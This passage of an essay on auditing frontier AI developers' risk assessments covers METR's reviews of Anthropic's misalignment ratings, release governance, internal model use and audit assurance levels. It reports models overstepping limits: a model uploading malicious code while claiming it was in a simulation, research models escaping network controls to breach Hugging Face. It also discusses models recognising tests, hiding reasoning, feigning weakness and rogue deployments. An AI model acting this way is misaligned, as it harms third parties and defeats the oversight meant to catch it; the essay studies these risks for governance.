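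A model with strong covert capabilities could get past most of Anthropic's checks for the same reason, so much of the rest of the argument depends on claim 1. An auditor with time to examine only one claim should probably choose claim 1.

The four limitations Anthropic lists affect these same parts of the argument. If covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes, claim 1 is false. If abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, experience with earlier models is a poor guide to new ones. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, the alignment assessment is weaker. Some context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, which would undermine claim 4. Anthropic deserves credit for listing these limitations, but an auditor would also want to know how much the rating would change if each one turned out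 to be real.

Claim 7 is harder to test, since an auditor can point out a missing route to catastrophe but can't show that the list is complete. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report listed nine routes. The August report lists eight, and an auditor could at least ask why it no longer includes leaks meant to damage the developer.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may find mistakes that people can check for themselves. Claude's agreement would be much weaker evidence that the assessment is right, because the question is whether people can trust models like Claude.

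### What "low" means

The rating describes the expected harm that remains after safeguards, meaning the chance of a catastrophe weighted by how bad it would be. Anthropic states it in words, without a probability. In the 2025 pilot, it explained "very low" as meaning no "significant risk" of the models acting on their own in ways that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. It didn't define "significant", so the explanation mostly replaces one vague word with another. Readers can tell that "low" is worse than "very low", but not how much worse.

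When a risk rating has no number, people can agree on the label and still disagree about the risk. Suppose two managers at Heron's developer both sign a report that rates the risk of a catastrophe this year as "low". One means a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other means 1 in 50. Their estimates differ by a factor of 200, and they may never find out. Outside reviewers have the same problem. In the summary of its review of the 2025 pilot, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "low". In the body, it agreed that the risk from internal use of the same model was "very low".

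A label can also stay the same while the risk rises. In its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". If "very low" means anything under 1%, the risk could rise ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, without a change of label. A further rise to 1.1% would get more attention, despite being much smaller, because it would change the label.

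There is a reasonable case for describing risk in words rather than numbers, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and a figure such as 0.7% might look like a measurement when it was a guess. Anthropic could instead give a range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and state the assumptions behind each end. The range would convey the same uncertainty as words and make disagreements visible. The company could also make predictions that can be tested sooner, such as how many incidents of a given severity it expects to find in the next six months.

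### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE, it attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The incident that most concerned Anthropic involved Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Staff then edited the transcript to make that evidence more obvious and ran the model again. It acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

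An auditor has to decide whether an incident like this was caused mainly by the misconfigured test environment, which would mostly count against the company's safeguards, or by the model's own conduct, which would count against the claims about alignment. Anthropic has given different accounts of the cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

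Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so they are known misalignment. The incidents therefore bear most directly on claim 2, that known misalignment will do little expected harm.

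Anthropic also gave the August rating before it had studied all the relevant evidence. On 9 September, it was still planning an alignment assessment of a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### METR's three reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment for three different reports. It agreed with the risk rating each time, but its criticisms became more serious.

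METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was part of a trial run. Anthropic's policy at the time required an argument that risk is low only for more capable models, but the company practised on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

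METR had good access for this review. It read unredacted drafts, a critique by an internal team at Anthropic, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its verdict to depend on, but it could not publish the answers. METR judged the redactions in the public version to be small and justified.

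For each claim, METR graded the information and the reasoning separately and then gave its own view. A draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR thought none of the issues was serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

Several objections were about whether the evidence was relevant. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign of its limited abilities. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then use it less and trust it with less. METR thought such a model might benefit from misleading researchers about how fast abilities were growing. METR also wanted Anthropic to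 identify which evidence, if wrong, would change its conclusion.

The main disagreement was over what Opus 4's written reasoning could reveal. METR thought the model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without needing to write it down, and that the report's tests might not expose it. METR still considered this unlikely, given its experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

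Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the review and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. The reviews also led Anthropic to revise its threat models and to change its training so that a model's written reasoning would reflect what it was doing more faithfully. That reasoning may have become less reliable since, because a model may learn to write what scores well if training rewards or penalises what it writes while it reasons. According to commentary by thezvi, the August 2026 report discusses how Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot".

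The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was published in March and covered Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The model's limited reliability on complex tasks was no longer a main claim in Anthropic's argument, but helped support another, that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. METR again drew on the unredacted report and other non-public materials. It reviewed the version it first received and then a revised version separately, so readers can tell which problems were there at the start.

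METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment assessment as a test. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate both test recognition and misaligned reasoning that isn't clearly visible in what a model writes when it reasons.

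METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR could reasonably use this evidence in March, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model, so the argument for "very low" was weaker then than METR's agreement might suggest. METR also relied on outside evidence to accept the February verdict on automated research.

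For the third review, in October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues had much less material. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The terms, which METR expected to change for later reviews, let Anthropic veto publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback on the draft but did not change any of its conclusions.

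The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low in July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found nothing misleading about what Anthropic left out.

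A review based on one document can still find gaps in the reasoning, because a conclusion may not follow from the evidence in the report even if every fact is correct. The reviewers' agreement with a conclusion is less reliable, because it depends on facts they could not check. Their criticisms apply to the report more than to the company, since Anthropic may have had better evidence that it didn't include.

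METR and Anthropic also reached the same rating for partly different reasons. None of the eight main claims in the August report is simply that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Claim 1 comes closest, but it covers only covert capabilities. So Anthropic's readers might reasonably have taken the rating as a sign that its alignment work and safeguards were doing well, whereas METR accepted it mostly for another reason.

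### When the rating is right and the method is weak

A reviewer who accepts a rating may still doubt that the same method would work for the next model. Suppose the method used by Heron's developer gives a "low" rating to 95% of low-risk models and 60% of dangerous ones. Heron has limited abilities, so before the assessment there is only a 2% chance that it is dangerous. A "low" rating reduces that chance to 1.3%. The rating is very probably right, but it would have been almost as likely to be right without the assessment.

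Heron's successor is much more capable, and the chance that it is dangerous is 30% before it is assessed. If the same method rates it "low", the chance is still 21%. The developer could therefore publish two "low" ratings in a row, using the same method and equally careful staff, and the second would deserve far less trust. A "low" rating from a better method, one that gave "low" to only 10% of dangerous models, would reduce the chance to about 4%.

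Developers can reasonably rely on a model's limited abilities to argue that risk is low. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims are, and abilities are usually easier to measure than aims. For a weak model, this may be the best argument available. But developers are trying to make their models more capable, so the argument gets weaker with each generation, and claims about alignment and safeguards have to replace it. Anthropic acknowledged something similar in its assessment of Mythos Preview, saying it would need to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low.

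An auditor can test a method on a model known to be misaligned. One team would train a model with a hidden flaw, and another would assess it as usual without knowing whether it had one. If the assessors rated the risk from several such models "low", the developer would have reason to distrust its "low" ratings for real models. Anthropic already uses deliberately misaligned models as part of its evidence. But planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so finding them would be weaker evidence about the method than missing them.

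The auditor can also look at what earlier assessments missed or played down. Anthropic raised its rating in August, which is some evidence that its process can produce unwelcome answers. But in earlier assessments it had already found the two tendencies it later blamed for the cyberattacks, and it had still rated the risk "very low". It changed the rating only after it discovered the attacks.

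## Auditing the decision to release or use a model

A risk rating doesn't settle what a developer should do with a model. Suppose everyone at Heron's developer now accepts Team B's estimate that releasing Heron would add one expected attack in 50 years. The head of research still wants to release it, because hospitals could use it to find new drugs. The head of safeguards thinks no drug programme is worth that risk. They agree about the danger, so another test of Heron would not end the argument.

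An auditor has no special authority on that question either, but can check whether the people who accepted the risk were entitled to, knew what they were accepting, and kept to their own conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, makes acceptance a separate step after the risk analysis, as the EU's code of practice also requires. If OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. For Heron, one condition might be that jailbreakers start to get past the filter more than one time in ten. A year later, an auditor can check whether that has happened and, if so, whether anyone reopened the decision.

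OpenAI is vaguer about how much risk is acceptable. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but its framework sets no maximum probability for such an incident. The framework does describe a safety margin, since OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed it. An auditor could therefore check how OpenAI reached a verdict but not compare it with a numerical limit.

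### Who decides and who can object

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release or use a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report. Under changes Anthropic made in April 2026, it also approves the choice of reviewers and gets regular briefings. None of these powers lets it veto a release. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can now make an informal inquiry before deciding whether to report it.

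Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has an oversight role for European purposes. An auditor would want to see every recommendation that the leadership rejected, the reasons for rejecting it, and the date the committee heard about it, because the committee can't do much about a rejection it learns of after the launch.

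At Google DeepMind, whose September 2025 framework no longer named its oversight councils, an auditor would have to begin by finding out who decides.

Even a clear chart can be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but an auditor with access to staff could probably find out in an afternoon by asking who did the last assessment and whom they reported to.

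### What the release file can settle

The records of a release decision usually include a launch checklist, minutes of the approval meeting, an escalation log for staff concerns, and a list of exceptions, meaning permissions to skip or postpone a step. Suppose an auditor puts Heron's records in order of date:

- 2 March: specialists begin red teaming, planned for ten working days.
- 6 March: the sales team promises customers a launch on 20 March.
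- 9 March: red teaming ends after six days.
- 13 March: the head of Team B writes in the escalation log that nobody has tested the filter on contractors' accounts.
- 16 March: the release committee approves the launch on condition that the filter works on every account. The minutes read "risks discussed, no objections".
- 18 March: the risk report is signed.
- 19 March: the launch manager grants an exception for contractors' accounts.
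- 20 March: Heron goes on sale.
- 27 March: engineers switch on the filter for contractors.

The committee approved the launch two days before anyone signed the risk report. That may be harmless if the committee had a nearly final draft and only proofreading remained. The auditor should compare that draft with the signed version. If the rating or a main argument changed in between, the committee accepted the risk before the report had finished describing it.

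An auditor can't tell from publication dates whether a developer finished its risk report before releasing the model. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, when the model's system card was already out. The company may well have finished an internal version before the release, but an auditor would need the dated file to know.

The committee's condition was not met at launch, but this was not formally a breach because the launch manager had granted an exception. The auditor should ask whether a launch manager may waive a condition set by the committee. Counting exceptions across releases also helps, because one exception may reflect an unusual case, but if every launch needs one, the condition no longer restricts launches.

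The minutes omit the objection from Team B. Perhaps an answer on 14 March satisfied the team's head, or perhaps nobody told the committee about the objection. The auditor can ask everyone involved separately. The auditor should also ask about long runs of agreement. If at least one committee member had serious doubts about one release in five, the chance of twelve releases in a row without a recorded objection would be about 7%.

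Finally, the testers stopped four days early, the working day after the sales team promised a date. They may have stopped because they had already shown that Heron was dangerous enough to need the filter, in which case four more days would have added little. The auditor should look for a reason written down at the time. Deadlines affect test quality, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024.

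Escalation logs can be revealing even when a company handles a problem fairly well. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

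That is five times the limit, if the limit applied. The alert may have had a lower priority, or staff may have had a good reason to keep watching. An auditor would ask what priority the alert had, who decided to wait, and what they knew at the time. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must still give the order.

### Using a model inside the company

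A developer that asks these questions only before a public launch will ask them too late for some models. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* compares AI companies with biology laboratories. A pathogen can leak out of a laboratory, and an AI model might escape from a company by exploiting the security code it helps to write. A car maker, by contrast, can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without endangering other people.

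*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a developer that unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers. The model could gain increasing access while its influence on later models went unnoticed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum, and improve their security against theft before building stronger models.

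In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, so no release decision would have covered it. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model either. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

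A review before staff use would not have caught this model, because it was still being tested. Developers also need a decision point during research. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Under OpenAI's November 2026 rule, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In staff use, the model is no longer isolated and has access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that before staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how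 easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real coding work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have.

According to the same account, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check these decisions, so an auditor should ask which ones it checked and how it chose them. The auditor also needs to know when an employee first used the model outside isolation. If that was before the review, or if two hundred people already had access labelled "research", the review came too late.

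Anthropic addresses internal use mainly through its risk reports. In its current policy, it expects the risk of sabotage by misaligned models to apply first to models used heavily within AI companies, because such a model could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. The company also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Controls that even the chief executive could not easily get around appear only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

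Those logs would be very useful to an auditor. But a risk report can describe internal use accurately and still appear after that use began, while OpenAI's rule at least sets a specific point for the review. Anthropic may have internal approvals that serve the same purpose, and an auditor could ask to see one.

Researchers might reasonably object that a review before internal use delays the experience that reveals problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited staff use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. But the case also supports a review, since the damage stayed small partly because few people had access. A sensible first decision might be to let twenty people use Heron for two weeks with full logging, and then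 decide again.

### When a rival releases first

Some developers reserve the right to use weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company lower its requirements if it could confirm that another developer had released a model with a High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so these terms may change.

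OpenAI's clause means its standard can drop if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's higher standard applies only once its rivals are careful. Anthropic won't commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone, but it has made separate commitments to stay in line with them when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". In practice, both companies make some of their protections depend on what others do.

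The case for such clauses is that what matters is the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It says this has not happened yet. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as blocking legitimate biologists, which are harder to justify if attackers can get the same help from another developer's model.

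The Heron example shows why this argument is appealing and where it fails. On Team B's figures, Heron adds 0.02 expected attacks a year with its filter and 0.04 without it. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter. If attackers use whichever model is least protected, the added risk is already 0.04, and Heron's developer could switch off its filter without increasing it. Suppose the developer does so, and six months later the rival installs a filter as good as Heron's was. The added risk stays at 0.04 because Heron is now the unprotected model. If Heron had kept its filter, the risk would have fallen back to 0.02.

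OpenAI's requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's would prevent Heron's developer from removing the filter completely. But the least careful company would still determine the minimum standard, since almost any filter is better than none. The developer also has to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from the outside, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the model is strong and the safeguards are weak.

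Critics also object that Anthropic's rewrite broke earlier promises. Mowshowitz argues that many people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions. In a comment under Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky's side can answer that integrity doesn't require keeping a promise that makes the world less safe. Whether the old promise would have done so depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, and every developer has a motive to overestimate the good it does.

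An auditor can't resolve this, but can insist on a proper record. The record should name the rival model, give the evidence of its abilities and missing safeguards, and list exactly which protections the developer relaxed. It should also set a date or event for restoring them, so that Heron's filter doesn't stay off after the reason for switching it off has gone.

### An internal audit function

Developers need someone to keep checking these files between outside reviews. The December 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes permanent internal audit teams for this, like those at listed companies and banks. Internal auditors assess a company's governance, risk management and controls, and report directly to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Under the proposal, a chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan based on the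 company's largest risks, and the board would approve it.

The work has three layers, which the paper rates for how fast findings go out of date and how much the audits hold up releases:

| Layer | What the auditors would check for Heron | Findings go out of date | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the dangerous-capability tests and the filter work as claimed | Quickly | High |
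| System | Whether access controls, logs and monitoring catch problems in daily use | At a moderate pace | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, override a safeguard or escalate a concern | Slowly | Low |

The governance layer covers most of this section's questions and is also the cheapest. The paper recommends combining layers, because a committee with a sound approval procedure can still rely on a broken filter, and a launch manager may be able to waive a filter that works.

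Internal auditors' main advantage over outside auditors is continuous access. They should in principle be able to see anything, including unannounced models, without negotiating a contract each time. They can also keep up with releases better. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an outside auditor who visited once a year would arrive after two or three release decisions had already taken effect. An internal auditor could have attended Heron's meeting on 16 March and asked why Team B's objection was not on the agenda.

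One objection is that employees can't check their employer, because the company pays them, they may own its shares, and their next job may depend on the managers they criticise. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. The internal audit paper itself cites a warning by Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, that independence will be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

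The reporting line changes whom the auditors have to please. If the board appoints the chief audit executive, sets their pay and alone can dismiss them, an angry head of research has much less power over them. A company can also hire outside specialists to work under its own audit chief. OpenAI is trying a different arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that places outside evaluators inside the company.

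Having auditors answer only to the board is a good way to deal with pressure from managers, but it doesn't help if the board wants the release as much as the managers do, because the auditors have no one else to report the problem to. Their work could still be valuable to an outsider who came later, if that person could read all of their reports and see which findings the board had left unresolved at each launch.

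## What auditors may see and how sure they can be

An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access, time and methods. Suppose one outsider spends a year reading every internal audit report at Heron's developer, and another spends a week with a slide deck. Both could write "we found no serious problems", but readers should trust the first much more. A high assurance level isn't necessarily good news, since an auditor can be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor.

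Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. At the lowest level, auditors mainly use an API, which lets them send requests to a model without seeing its internals. The proposal's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
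| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
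| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

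Auditors mostly take the company's honesty for granted at levels below AAL-3, but not at AAL-3 or above. Someone who believed that the company would take any chance to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for people with that level of distrust, for example if the United States and China had to verify each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

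In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Auditors have made progress since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October resembled an AAL-2 audit in several ways, including its length, its interviews and its use of internal data.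 But METR was measuring the pace of research, while an AAL-2 auditor would also rerun some of the company's safety tests and check whether staff had followed the release procedure.

The next step was longer-term access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. This access is closer to AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything in the company, which few employees can do. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam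 Altman, promised in September.

### What a clean sample is worth

Auditors at AAL-2 can't read everything, so they have to sample. Suppose Heron's developer made 200 risk decisions last year, such as dropping a test question or granting an exception, and 10 of them were flawed. An auditor picks 20 at random and examines them so carefully that no flaw in them could escape notice. The chance that the sample contains none of the flawed decisions is

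(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

So about one time in three, the auditor will write a clean report on a company that got 5% of its decisions wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one flawed decision, the auditor would have to examine 51 of the 200.

An auditor who finds no flawed decisions in a random sample of 20 can be fairly confident that fewer than 27 of all the decisions were flawed. If there had been 27 or more, the sample would have included at least one of them over 95% of the time. But the auditor can't honestly report that there were no flawed decisions, or even that there were very few.

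A random sample is especially likely to miss a single disastrous decision. If only one of the 200 decisions was flawed, the auditor has a 90% chance of missing it. It therefore makes sense to examine every decision of the most dangerous kinds, such as waived safeguards and scores near a threshold, and to sample the rest at random.

An auditor is less likely to find a flaw if the company chooses the sample. A dishonest company could hand over 20 good decisions, leaving the auditor no chance of finding one. An honest company can also bias the sample. Suppose staff give the auditor a list of the 100 decisions with complete files, because those are easiest to review. Careless decisions tend to have incomplete files, so only 2 of the 10 flawed ones are on the list. If the auditor picks 20 from the list at random, the chance of missing both is 64%.

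The auditor's report might truthfully describe a random sample of 20 decisions, but a reader would also need to know that the sample came from a list of 100, who made the list, and what they left off. AAL-2 audits depend on these details because the auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Readers of an audit also see only a sample of what the auditor saw, and the company often has a say in choosing it. METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is the clearest case so far. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". Besides data on computing power and benchmark scores, METR received measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

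Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the published assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR disclosed this at the top of the assessment. The terms let METR say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other gaps where they occurred in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

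Readers can learn from these disclosures where the gaps are, but not how to interpret them. For example, METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be the most important finding for anyone trying to predict the next two years, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. An economist who suspected that a shortage of computing power would slow progress couldn't check whether METR had considered that properly.

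Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published benchmarks do. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers who trust METR can adopt its conclusion along with its uncertainty. Otherwise, they have mainly the benchmark data, which fit anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

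The amount a company redacts is a poor basis for ranking reviews, because there is less to redact when the reviewers have seen less. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only one internal report.

Evidence can also be missing without a redaction. Anthropic's February report on automated research summarised the staff survey and other internal evidence but didn't include the underlying data. METR noted in its updated review of the report that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. In its pilot with the four companies, METR flagged redactions if it judged them relevant enough to its conclusions, which it called "a subjective judgment call". Some supporting details were removed without a note. METR also offered the companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them drop out without publicity.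 If a company could leave quietly after seeing where the work was heading, the published results might make the industry look better than it was.

METR set out firmer terms in October 2026, when it published a statement of its approach to risk assessment and transparency. The right to disclose redactions at Anthropic came from this approach. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three lines of investigation:

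- Alignment: examine a developer's internal incidents, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.
- Control: work out whether the developer's own AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught.
- Research acceleration: measure how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

All three require internal records. An outsider with only the public version of Heron could not learn how many incidents its developer had recorded, or how closely staff watched the agents working on the company's code. METR also describes how it works with companies on projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. In these projects, the right to disclose that material was redacted matters almost as much as access, because readers who don't know that evidence is missing will overrate the evidence they see.

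### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its stated reason for the November redactions also relates to safety. If publishing a training method helped every rival move faster, an assessment meant to warn people about acceleration could contribute to that acceleration.

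Auditors can leak secrets too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models and ran up large charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that nobody got sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. An auditor that works for several developers is an attractive target because it may hold secrets from all of them. Developers may also worry that what an auditor learns at one company will reach another.

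The argument for openness is stronger in AI than in accounting. Investors accept an accountant's opinion without seeing the company's invoices, partly because accountants follow settled rules. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies don't yet make standard claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers can't develop good standards if the evidence stays private and they have to rely on the opinions of the few people who have seen it.

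Both sides have a point, but their arguments mostly apply to different material. Most people outside a company don't need its model weights or training recipes to judge whether it assessed a risk well, but they do need to know what it measured, roughly what it found and how much its conclusion depended on each result. Sometimes an auditor can publish a result without the confidential information behind it, as METR did with the speed-up of 1.97 that Brinsa mentions.

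Someone outside the company needs to decide the harder cases of redaction. Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to redact details of how it trains models, so an outsider can't tell which led to a particular redaction. A third party with access to the full text could check whether each redaction was necessary.

Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing secrets with auditors through arrangements borrowed from other industries. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on devices that it monitors. In a merger, a "clean team" may read a rival's confidential files but takes no part in business decisions that the files could influence. An audit firm could likewise let two people read Heron's training records under a strict confidentiality agreement while their colleagues saw only the conclusions. METR already limits who can see information internally, and *How we protect confidential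 information* (2026) describes its six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Auditors can also test a model in a secure evaluation environment, where they can't copy the model and the company can't see their questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this on protected chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. If records are too sensitive to share directly, an AI system could read them and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor would then have to trust its answers, which may be hard to justify if the audit is about whether such systems are trustworthy.

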